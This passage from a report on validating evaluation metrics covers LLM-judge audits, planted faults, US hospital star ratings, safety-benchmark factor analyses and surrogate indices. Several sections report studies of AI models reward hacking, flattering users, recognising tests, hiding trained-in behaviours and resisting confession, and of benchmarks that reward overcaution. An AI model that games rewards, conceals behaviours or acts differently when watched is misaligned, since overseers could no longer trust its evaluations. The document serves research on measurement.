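Gupta and colleagues checked the judge separately. They hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Forty transcripts leave considerable uncertainty about these figures. A standard way to calculate it is to transform the correlation r into

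z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which varies between samples in a roughly normal way. For a rank correlation from n cases, its standard error is about √(1.06 / (n − 3)). Here z is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.17, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.96 to 1.63. Converted back, this gives a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.93. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives roughly 0.57 to 0.86.

The interval doesn't cover other reasons why 0.86 may be too high. Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates, so its result is probably partly luck. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they say probably helps explain why those two did best. They settled on the prompts before the hand-labelling, so they did not fit them to these 40 labels. But they picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and a wide range raises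 a correlation. In a typical test of a well-behaved model, most transcripts would score low and the judge would have to distinguish between similar cases. With about three transcripts per behaviour, the check also can't show whether the judge is good at scoring any particular behaviour.

A rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, but a metric with a cut-off depends heavily on that level. If a judge added two points to every score below 9, its ranking would hardly change, but every 5 and 6 would count towards the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern.

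When each judge scored the same transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, gave almost identical scores each time, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

### Changing the model that runs the conversation

A model's quirks should not depend on who interviews it, so changing the interviewer tests whether the scores are stable. Gupta and colleagues had Opus 4.1 write scenarios for three of the quirks, then had four models run the conversations and Opus 4.1 judge them all. For the quirk of growing excitement, the average scores of the instructed and uninstructed models differed by about 6 points with most interviewers but by only 1 point with GPT-5. Anyone who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk barely existed. A low score may therefore mean that the interviewer failed to bring out the behaviour.

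Other settings changed the ranking of models. Gupta and colleagues measured self-preference in four Claude models, setting the models that ran the test to four different levels of reasoning effort. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.38 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 to 1 on which four random rankings would average 0.25. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias almost every time, but the order of the other three changed considerably. Rankings were more stable when they varied the length of the conversation (0.63) or the number of example transcripts (0.66).

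In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found even larger shifts with Petri, a related tool in which an "auditor" model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They used two auditors and sometimes gave them extra material, either a real codebase as inspiration or records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, most of them based on 20 conversations.

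| Model under test | Auditor | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

Grok 4.5's reward hacking score rose from 1.32, which suggests almost no reward hacking, to 9.07, which suggests a strong tendency towards it, when the records and the benchmark's abstract were included. The model and the panel of judges stayed the same. A follow-up experiment found that the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The effect also depended on how reward hacking was described, since the records made no difference when Slater and colleagues used another team's description. Sycophancy scores were steadier in that DeepSeek scored higher than Grok with both auditors when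 no extra material was included.

The tested model may really cheat more in some situations than in others, and the auditor decides which situations it meets, so these shifts are not necessarily errors by the judges. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the model. Slater and colleagues advise researchers to pilot such studies with several auditors, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the full configuration alongside any Bloom result. Some models also recognise that they are in a test. Gupta and colleagues saw this often in newer Claude models, which might behave differently in ordinary use.

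*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that classify outputs as harmful or harmless, found that their accuracy often fell to near chance when conditions differed from those in which developers had validated them. However, people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many plainly safe outputs that almost any judge would classify correctly. For example, a judge that classifies 900 plainly safe outputs correctly but only half of 100 doubtful ones is still right 95% of the time overall. The audit's result therefore applies only to flagged outputs. The audit also did not estimate how many harmful outputs the flagging judge missed.

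### Damaged and reworded outputs

Testers can also plant differences in the outputs themselves. Ryan and colleagues did this for AutoMetrics, which fits a weighted set of criteria to a small number of human ratings. A language model read the task and some examples, proposed one to three ways to make outputs worse, and then applied them, either subtly or obviously. It also made versions that were meant to be equally good, for example by rephrasing sentences or using synonyms. Two formulas summarise how a metric responds:

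Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[s_worse < s_orig]

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s_orig − s_same|

Here s_orig is the normalised score of an original output, s_worse and s_same are the scores of its damaged and equally good versions, and N is the number of outputs. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is therefore the share of damaged outputs that score lower than their originals. Stability falls as harmless changes to an output change its score more.

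On three tasks (simplified sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans), sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8%, compared with 50% for random scores. Stability was also better than for random scores on all three.

A metric needs both high sensitivity and high stability, because one that gives every output the same score has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. A metric can do well on both and still have a serious fault. Suppose its score falls from 0.70 to 0.69 whenever an output is damaged and from 0.70 to 0.60 whenever an output is only reworded. Its sensitivity is 100% and its stability is 0.90, but its score falls ten times as far for rewording as for damage. Sensitivity counts any fall, however small, so testers should also compare the sizes of the two changes.

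The sensitivity figures are much higher than the agreement with human raters on natural outputs. On the same three tasks, AutoMetrics put at most about 68% of pairs in the same order as the raters did. Some of this gap is expected, because natural pairs include outputs of nearly equal quality and human ratings are noisy. Still, a user who saw only the sensitivity figures would overestimate how well the metric ranks natural outputs.

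A language model devised the damage, and models trained on similar text may treat the same things as faults in writing. An LLM judge could therefore easily recognise another model's damage while both models miss faults that bother people. In a travel plan, for example, a model might remove details or muddle the order of the days, but not schedule a museum visit for a day the museum is closed. If it never plants that fault, a metric that ignores opening hours can still score 100%.

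As a check, Ryan and colleagues asked a colleague from outside the project to rate 30 original sentences, 30 reworded ones and 90 damaged ones. The ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80, so a human reader could usually see the damage. A metric with a higher sensitivity on these sentences would not necessarily be a better judge than this person, because it might only be less noisy, or it might respond to traces of the editing that have little to do with quality. One person's ratings of 150 sentences also can't show which kinds of fault the model failed to plant.

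Some evidence suggests that researchers can validate metrics using text damaged by a model instead of human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) found correlations above 0.9 between the two kinds of validation for question answering, but weaker agreement for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, perhaps because the model that damaged the text was less proficient in those languages. It warns against using the same model to damage the text and to judge it, and notes that testers must specify in advance which errors a metric should detect. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does this by planting exactly one error in each answer, such as a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship or an exaggerated claim, so testers can see which kinds a judge misses.

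### Planted traits and natural ones

A metric that misses an obvious planted trait will probably also miss a subtle natural one, so failing such a test is informative. Passing is weaker evidence, because a planted trait may be easier to detect than one that emerged during ordinary training. A model instructed to flatter will probably do so openly and often, whereas a model with a natural tendency to flatter may do so only with certain users or on certain topics.

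How a trait was planted can matter as much as what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models, using 14 behaviours that included nine of Bloom's ten quirks. An AI agent that did not know what to look for then questioned each model and made ten guesses. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, the guesses included the right behaviour in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the auditing tools the agent used. When models had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the figure was 22.2%. These rates do not apply directly to Bloom, which has an easier task because it starts from a description of the behaviour. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that even their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more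 diffusely.

A test can also succeed by detecting traces of how a trait was planted rather than the trait itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was a good way to find the false fact, because such words were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. The question would presumably be far less useful for finding a false belief that a model had picked up from ordinary text.

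In studies that compared planted errors with real ones, automated systems found the real ones harder to assess. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automated reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a similar gap in mathematics, where LLM judges did worse on the reasoning of real students than on synthetic solutions.

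People may judge planted errors realistic even when they differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of machine-written faulty programs for students' work and rated them more plausible than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5). The machine-written errors were mostly clean, textbook mistakes, with faulty conditions alone making up 46%. Real students' errors were messier, and 28% fitted none of the named categories. A judge that passed a test on the machine-written programs would have been tested on few errors like the students'.

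## Factor analyses of hospital safety ratings and AI benchmark scores

Factor analysis uses only the correlations among a metric's ingredients, without an outside check such as human ratings or planted differences. It scores each hospital or AI system on the latent factor, or hidden quality, that those correlations imply. This is attractive when nobody can observe the quality directly and people can't agree on how to weight the ingredients. The US government rated hospitals this way for almost five years, and AI researchers use related methods to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

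### The one-factor model

The simplest version assumes that a single hidden quality lies behind every measure:

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ.

Here xᵢ is a hospital's score on measure i, f is the hidden quality, λᵢ (lambda) is the measure's loading, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If x and f both have a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between the measure and f. The hidden quality then explains λᵢ² of the measure's variance and leaves 1 − λᵢ² unexplained. The correlation between measures i and j is λᵢλⱼ, because f is all they have in common.

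To estimate f for a particular hospital, the model adds up the hospital's scores with weights proportional to

λᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²).

Suppose there are three measures of safety, with loadings of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Measure | Loading | Unexplained variance | Loading ÷ unexplained variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical complications | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 9.74 | 94% |
| Infections | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 3% |
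| Falls | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 3% |

The first measure's loading is about three times the others', but its weight is about thirty times theirs. This is sensible if one quality drives all three measures and their errors are independent, because the first measure is then the most accurate indicator of that quality and should get most of the weight.

However, the weights do not depend on how much each problem harms patients. They would be the same if infections killed ten times as many people as surgical complications. The model gives more weight to measures that vary together with the others, so a measure of a serious danger that is unrelated to the rest would get no weight.

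The loadings can also depend on small differences. With three measures A, B and C, the model implies

λ_A² = r_AB × r_AC / r_BC,

where r is the correlation between two measures. In the example this is 0.285 × 0.285 / 0.09 = 0.9025, the square of 0.95. If infections and falls correlated at 0.12 instead of 0.09, the share of weight on surgical complications would drop from 94% to 76%. Among 1,000 hospitals, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.03.

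### The US hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, began giving most US hospitals one to five stars in July 2016. The Yale research centre YNHHSC/CORE developed the method and described it for CMS in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019). The rating combined 57 measures in seven groups. People fixed the group weights: 22% each for mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience, and 4% each for effectiveness, timeliness and the use of medical imaging. Within each group, a separate one-factor model estimated the weights of the individual measures anew for every release. A clustering algorithm then sorted the hospitals' total scores into the five star ratings.

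The safety group had eight measures: six infection rates, the rate of complications after hip and knee replacements, and PSI-90. PSI-90 was a composite of ten complications, including pressure ulcers, falls that break a hip, and sepsis after surgery. It historically had a loading above 0.90, while no other measure in the group had one above 0.20.

Rush University Medical Center in Chicago worked out in 2018 what this meant for the scores. According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*, Rush found that a single measure accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety score. In the first four releases that measure was PSI-90, and in the latest it was hip and knee complications. Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, calculated the weights independently for December 2017, and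 they put PSI-90 above 99%. (Adelman, of the University of Chicago, thanks a Rush executive for inspiring the paper.)

None of the rated "critical access" hospitals, which are rural hospitals with at most 25 beds, reported PSI-90. Some reported only one of the other seven measures, infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*, which had a loading of 0.01. These hospitals therefore got safety scores close to the national average, however good or bad their records on these infections were.

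Rush had five stars before the switch to hip and knee complications, a measure that covers far fewer patients than PSI-90. In a preview of the July 2018 ratings, it had three, although it had improved on many measures. Nationally, 152 of 3,630 hospitals (4.2%) moved by two stars or more, compared with 1.9% in the previous release. CMS decided not to publish these ratings. Rush received four stars in the new ratings released in February 2019, according to Chicago Booth's *How to help fix the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services’ flawed hospital rating system*.

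### How a hospital can improve and lose stars

Adelman showed that under this model a hospital can improve on every measure, relative to all other hospitals, and still get a lower score. For example, a group might have four measures in which A correlates only with B, and C only with D. The measures reflect two factors, but the model allows only one, so it gives all the weight to the pair with the stronger correlation. If A and B correlate at 0.501 and C and D at 0.499, only A and B count toward the score, and swapping the two correlations would make only C and D count.

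Suppose a hospital is 1.5 standard deviations above average on measures A and B and 1.0 below average on C and D. If the model uses A and B, the hospital's average score is 1.5. The next year it improves to 1.7 on A and B and −0.6 on C and D, but the correlations have shifted slightly and the model now uses C and D, so its average falls to −0.6. The hospital's managers could not have prevented this, because the weights depend on correlations across all hospitals in the country.

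This is mathematically possible, and Rush's case is similar but not identical, since Rush improved on many measures but not all. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that CMS disputed Rush's analysis. Adelman quotes an official who said it was unsurprising that updating a measure would change hospitals' performance and therefore their stars. YNHHSC/CORE made the same case in more detail, explaining that PSI-90 had changed a great deal since the previous release, with new diagnosis codes, an entirely new data period and new weights for the harm each complication causes. The centre called the shifts in ratings modest, though somewhat larger than expected, and stressed that the data, not the agency, determined the loadings.

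That explains why the ratings changed. But a hospital's score could change a lot when its own record had barely changed, so a change in rating is not good evidence of a change in safety.

The agency's own figures also cast doubt on the assumption of a single factor. Analysts often check this assumption by dividing the variation captured by the strongest factor by the variation captured by the second strongest, and YNHHSC/CORE used a ratio of 3 as a guide. The ratio was 2.34 for safety, compared with about 9.5 for mortality, where the loadings were also balanced and stable.

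The safety loadings depended heavily on a technical choice as well. CMS gave more influence to scores based on larger numbers, but the measures counted different things, such as procedures for some infections and days in hospital for others. YNHHSC/CORE tried three alternatives on the data for February 2019:

| Safety measure | Weighted by volume (the method in use) | By the logarithm of volume | By the precision of the score | Unweighted |
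|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Central-line infections | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Catheter infections | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Infections after colon surgery | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Infections after hysterectomy | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MRSA infections | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
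| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The hospitals and their records are the same in every column, but the factor is almost identical to PSI-90 with the method in use and mostly about infections with any of the other three. Calling all four factors "safety" hides that they are different quantities.

The same sensitivity may explain why YNHHSC/CORE and Rush and Adelman seem to disagree about July 2018. YNHHSC/CORE lists loadings for that month of 0.88 for PSI-90 and 0.20 for hip and knee complications, but it had already revised the volumes it used for the infection measures and probably recalculated the July figures with them. If so, the revision was enough to restore PSI-90's dominance, although several advisers had expected it to make little practical difference.

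A large weight on PSI-90 can be defensible. Adelman proposed basing weights on the number of patients each measure affects, a rationale that a patient could accept. Among hospitals that reported PSI-90, this approach gave it an average of 17 of the 22 percentage points for safety. The factor model gave PSI-90 an even larger weight, but for reasons unrelated to the number of patients affected.

In December 2020, CMS (2020) announced that it would replace the model with simple averages and reduce the seven groups to five. The first ratings under the new rules appeared in April 2021 (AAMC, *Digging deeper into your Overall Hospital Star Rating*, 2021). With fixed weights, a hospital that improves on every measure relative to other hospitals always gets a higher group score, although its stars can still fall if the cut-offs between categories move. Equal weights are also a value judgement, since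 infections after hysterectomies now count as much as a composite of ten complications. They also don't solve the problem of missing data. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) reports that ratings remained volatile for hospitals with few measures, especially small and rural ones.

### Safetywashing and the capability factor

AI researchers have mostly used these methods to check existing metrics. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. If they measure capability, a developer could train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

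Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Unlike a factor model, it does not separate shared variation from each benchmark's own error. The component captured 71% of the variance, so a single number described most of the differences between the models. They then correlated it with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

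| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
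| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.675. That standard is a little too low because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. If 12 benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675, a thirteenth of the same kind would correlate with their combined score at about 0.81. Compared with 0.81, the first three benchmarks in the table look just like capability tests, while Chatbot Arena seems to measure something else as well.

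MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test correlate negatively with capability, and Ren and colleagues treat them as distinct from it. But a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as one of 0.67, and the sycophancy result suggests that more capable models flattered users more. With only 26 models, the estimate for Discrim-Eval is compatible with values from about −0.1 to 0.6.

A high correlation with capability undermines the claim that a higher benchmark score reflects work on safety in particular, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is invalid. A more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and its users may be safer for it. The correlation can also depend on the formula used to compute the score. On one set of questions, the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error, another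 measure of those probabilities, correlated at only 0.20.

### Factor analyses from 2026

The models in that study are now several generations old, but the general capability factor has persisted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten capability benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so the benchmarks clearly have something in common, unlike the measures in the hospital safety group.

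It is less clear what the benchmarks share. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and model size (the number of parameters) accounted for about 47% of the differences in that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was partly a stand-in for size and built a factor model that includes size explicitly. No factor dominated in this version, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a version without size, which only stretched the scale of scores near its ends, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size did not break up the dominant factor. Whether "general capability" appears as one thing or several can therefore depend on the scale researchers use for the scores.

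Scores on different safety benchmarks share much less variance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly. Its error index was 0.32, and researchers usually accept at most 0.10. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well by one standard index.

The largest of the three factors was strictness of refusal. HarmBench and two other benchmarks loaded on one end, and a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests loaded on the other. A model that scores high on this factor refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so a developer who used it as a safety score would reward overcaution. The second factor, which combined TruthfulQA with a benchmark called Do-Not-Answer, was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01). The second and third factors each rested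 on only two benchmarks, which is weak evidence that either is a distinct kind of safety.

Other studies also find that safety measures do not reflect a single quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, because a concept such as harmlessness may have several independent parts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, the only benchmark in a widely used safety suite that still distinguished between the latest models. It rejected the idea that the HarmBench score reflects a single dimension, so two models with equal scores could have quite different weaknesses.

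A large first component can be misleading in small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of AI agents, and the first component captured 48.7% of the variance. Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data loaded in the same direction as capability, while refusal to carry out harmful tasks loaded in the opposite direction. Yet the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. When the researchers repeated the analysis on rankings and compared it with random data of the same size, no factor was distinguishable from chance. They therefore did not infer a common safety factor, although an algorithm that automatically used the first component as its safety metric would still have produced a score.

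The correlations also depend on how people run the tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ran each of five safety benchmarks under different testing procedures and found that scores depended on the procedure as well as the model. A factor that appears under one procedure may therefore not appear under another. The paper also found that construct validity held for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for those that depend on norms or context.

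### Perplexity as a single yardstick

If a single number could measure capability, a policy could use it to limit how capable AI systems become. Suppose AI companies agreed not to build models with a perplexity below a set value. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. Companies could still make models more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, because this training can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The strong common factor among capability benchmarks suggests that a single number can rank existing models fairly well. But developers built those models without such a limit, and perplexity might track ability much less closely once companies had a reason to keep it high.

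## Randomised trials that check short-term indicators against later outcomes

A long randomised trial can show whether a treatment that improves an index also improves what people care about. Factor analysis can't show this because it uses no outcome data. In a trial, researchers assign a treatment at random, take early measurements and wait for the outcome. They then compare the effect that occurred with the effect that a metric would have predicted from the early data. Few trials run long enough, but those that do are the most direct test of metrics used to judge interventions.

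### The surrogate index

Most of these tests concern the surrogate index, the long-term outcome that a fitted model predicts from several short-term measurements. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method for economists who would otherwise wait years to learn whether a programme worked. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2025.

The method needs two datasets. The experimental sample records who received the treatment and everyone's short-term measurements, but not the long-term outcome. The observational sample records the same short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, but need not include anyone who received the treatment.

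Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate the method with a cash transfer to parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the transfer will help the children finish high school at 18, but they have data only up to age ten. They proceed in three stages (the numbers here are invented):

1. In the observational sample, they fit a model that predicts graduation from measurements at age ten. Suppose it puts a child's chance of graduating at 0.20 + 0.50 × enrolment + 0.10 × test score, where enrolment is 1 or 0 and the score is in standard deviations from the average.
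2. They apply this formula to every child in the trial. The result is the child's surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index in the two arms. If the transfer raised enrolment from 80% to 86% and scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.50 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

In general, let Y be the long-term outcome, S the short-term measurements and X any background characteristics. The index is

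h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which the researchers estimate in the observational sample. In a trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment, the estimated long-term effect is

τ̂ = (average of h among the treated) − (average of h among the untreated).

This gives the true effect, apart from chance, under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means the treated and untreated groups were similar to begin with, which randomisation ensures. Comparability means the short-term measurements predict the outcome in the same way in both samples. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition applied to the short-term measurements taken together, means that once we know them, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome.

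Surrogacy is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend, even with several measurements. If the transfer also kept some teenagers from leaving school for a job at 16, no measurement at age ten would reflect that. Athey and colleagues point out that the three assumptions together have no testable implications while the long-term outcome is missing. Checking them requires a trial that has already recorded that outcome.

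### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues checked short-term indicators against later outcomes using a trial that randomly assigned places in GAIN, a California programme. GAIN offered job training and help with job searches to unemployed people in the late 1980s. Records for four counties cover the following nine years.

In Riverside, where the effects were largest, an index based on employment in the first six quarters very closely predicted the measured effect on average employment over nine years. Without the index, researchers who averaged employment to date would have needed six and a quarter years of data to get an estimate within the margin of error of the nine-year result. Employment in any single quarter gave a highly biased estimate because the effect rose and fell over time in a complicated way.

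The index was also more precise than the direct measurement, with a standard error 35% smaller. Direct measurement would need about 2.4 times as many participants to match that precision. The index is more precise because it ignores everything that happens to people after the first six quarters. Under the surrogacy assumption, those later events only add noise to the estimate of the programme's effect.

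The Riverside result is less impressive than it first appears, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, a sixth of the outcome. Athey and colleagues also found that six quarters were enough by comparing predictions with a known answer, whereas someone evaluating a new programme would have to choose the period in advance. The other three counties provide a fairer test, because the index was built from Riverside data. It correctly predicted small effects in Los Angeles, medium ones in Alameda and San Diego, and the largest in Riverside. The counties ran different kinds of programme, some emphasising quick employment and others education, but all four were part of one evaluation in one state, and past employment is unusually closely related to future employment.

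Athey and colleagues therefore proposed a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### Nine trials with the long-term outcome hidden

Bernard and colleagues tested the method much more widely, using nine trials from development economics with follow-ups between 5 and 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and a programme to delay marriage in Bangladesh.

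For each long-term outcome, the researchers first measured the treatment's effect directly. They then removed that outcome from the experimental sample, predicted it from earlier survey rounds and estimated the effect again from the predictions. They used the control group as the observational sample, which favours the method because the model was fitted to people from the same trial as those whose outcomes it had to predict.

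An algorithm chose the indicators in several versions of the test. The lasso is a regression that limits the total size of its coefficients. It finds the values that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢᵀβ)², subject to Σ|βⱼ| ≤ λ.

A small limit λ forces many coefficients to exactly zero, and the measurements that remain are the chosen surrogates. Bernard and colleagues also devised a variant, the M-lasso, which keeps measurements that predict either the outcome or who received the treatment. It is meant to catch indicators that the treatment changes, even if their link to the outcome is modest.

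The algorithms often chose an earlier version of the outcome, such as income after four years when the outcome was income after nine. In Colombia, where the outcome was university or college enrolment, they chose high school enrolment and taking the school-leaving exam. They also often chose markers for missing answers, which can predict an outcome without being a plausible cause of it.

The table shows results for 743 combinations of outcome, treatment and surrogates, in standard deviations of the outcome. These versions used no background characteristics.

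| Method | Average bias | Spread of bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best surrogate | −0.059 | 0.093 | 0.110 |
| Regression on all surrogates | −0.049 | 0.093 | 0.105 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.115 |

The average effect in these trials was 0.105, so an underestimate of 0.05 means the index captured only about half of it. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With only nine studies, the average bias is uncertain, and for two of the five methods it was not significantly different from zero.

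Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the benefits, which works for the average but is unreliable for a single estimate. The spread of the bias is larger than its average, so if the biases are roughly normal, the M-lasso overestimates the effect in more than a quarter of cases.

The underestimate most likely arose because the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. If deworming raises income through both schooling and social skills, and the survey records only schooling, the index will leave out part of the benefit. Bernard and colleagues also attribute the underestimate to models predicting values too close to the average. This is less convincing, because even a perfect surrogate index varies less between people than the outcome does. Predictions for individuals can be much too close to the average even when the predicted difference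 between the two arms is correct.

### Prediction accuracy and bias

Across the trials, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in the observational sample ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. Bernard and colleagues found no relationship between how well a model predicted outcomes and how accurately it estimated the treatment's effect. Comparing outcomes within the same study, they estimated that raising the correlation from 0 to 1 would change the average size of the bias by −0.003, with a standard error of 0.015.

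A variable can predict an outcome well without predicting how a treatment will change it. For example, a child's vocabulary at age ten may be an excellent predictor of graduation, but if a cash transfer doesn't affect vocabulary, its contribution to the prediction is the same in both arms of the trial and cancels out. Only variables that the treatment changes can contribute to the estimated effect.

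Algorithms that choose metrics automatically usually select indicators for their predictive accuracy, as AutoMetrics does. These trials give no reason to think that such accuracy makes a metric more useful for judging interventions, even when it holds up on new data.

The size of the bias may also depend on the complexity of the treatment. It averaged 0.059 for simple treatments, such as a cash grant, and 0.107 for complex ones, such as psychotherapy, but there were only 16 treatments and the difference was not significant. The bias also seemed to grow with the number of years between the surrogates and the outcome, but this trend was not significant either. The sample may make the method look more accurate than it is, because researchers tend to return after many years to trials whose early results were promising.

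### Precision is not accuracy

The index's standard errors averaged 52% of those from direct measurement. Direct measurement would need about 3.7 times as many people to match that precision. But the standard error reflects only chance variation, not bias. For example, an index that predicted the same value for everybody would have a standard error of zero and would show no effect for any treatment.

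Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the size of the trial. With a typical bias of 0.102, the index has a smaller expected squared error only if the direct estimate's standard error is above about 0.12 standard deviations, which means fewer than about 280 people in a trial that assigns individuals to two equal groups. In a larger trial, it is better to use the real outcome once it is available, but a government that must decide before then can't.

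### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Technology companies run far more randomised trials than development economists do. These trials, called A/B tests, compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 tests of recommendation algorithms at the streaming company Netflix, with 1,098 experimental versions, or arms.

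The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The index predicted this average from the same measure on each of the first 14 days:

average over 63 days = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄ + error,

where Y₁ is a member's value on day 1, and so on. Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights either from the same members before the test or from a similar test. On average, the index and the direct measurement gave almost the same effects, and they led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time.

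That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most new versions make no detectable difference. After 63 days, 79% of the arms showed no significant effect, so an index that never detected anything would have agreed with the direct measurement 79% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues give more informative figures for the arms that Netflix would have launched, meaning those with a significant positive effect. Of the arms that the index would have launched, 79% also qualified after 63 days (its precision). Of those that qualified after 63 days, the index found 65% (its recall). Suppose 100 of 1,000 arms qualify:

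| | Qualifies after 63 days | Does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| Index says don't launch | 35 | 883 | 918 |
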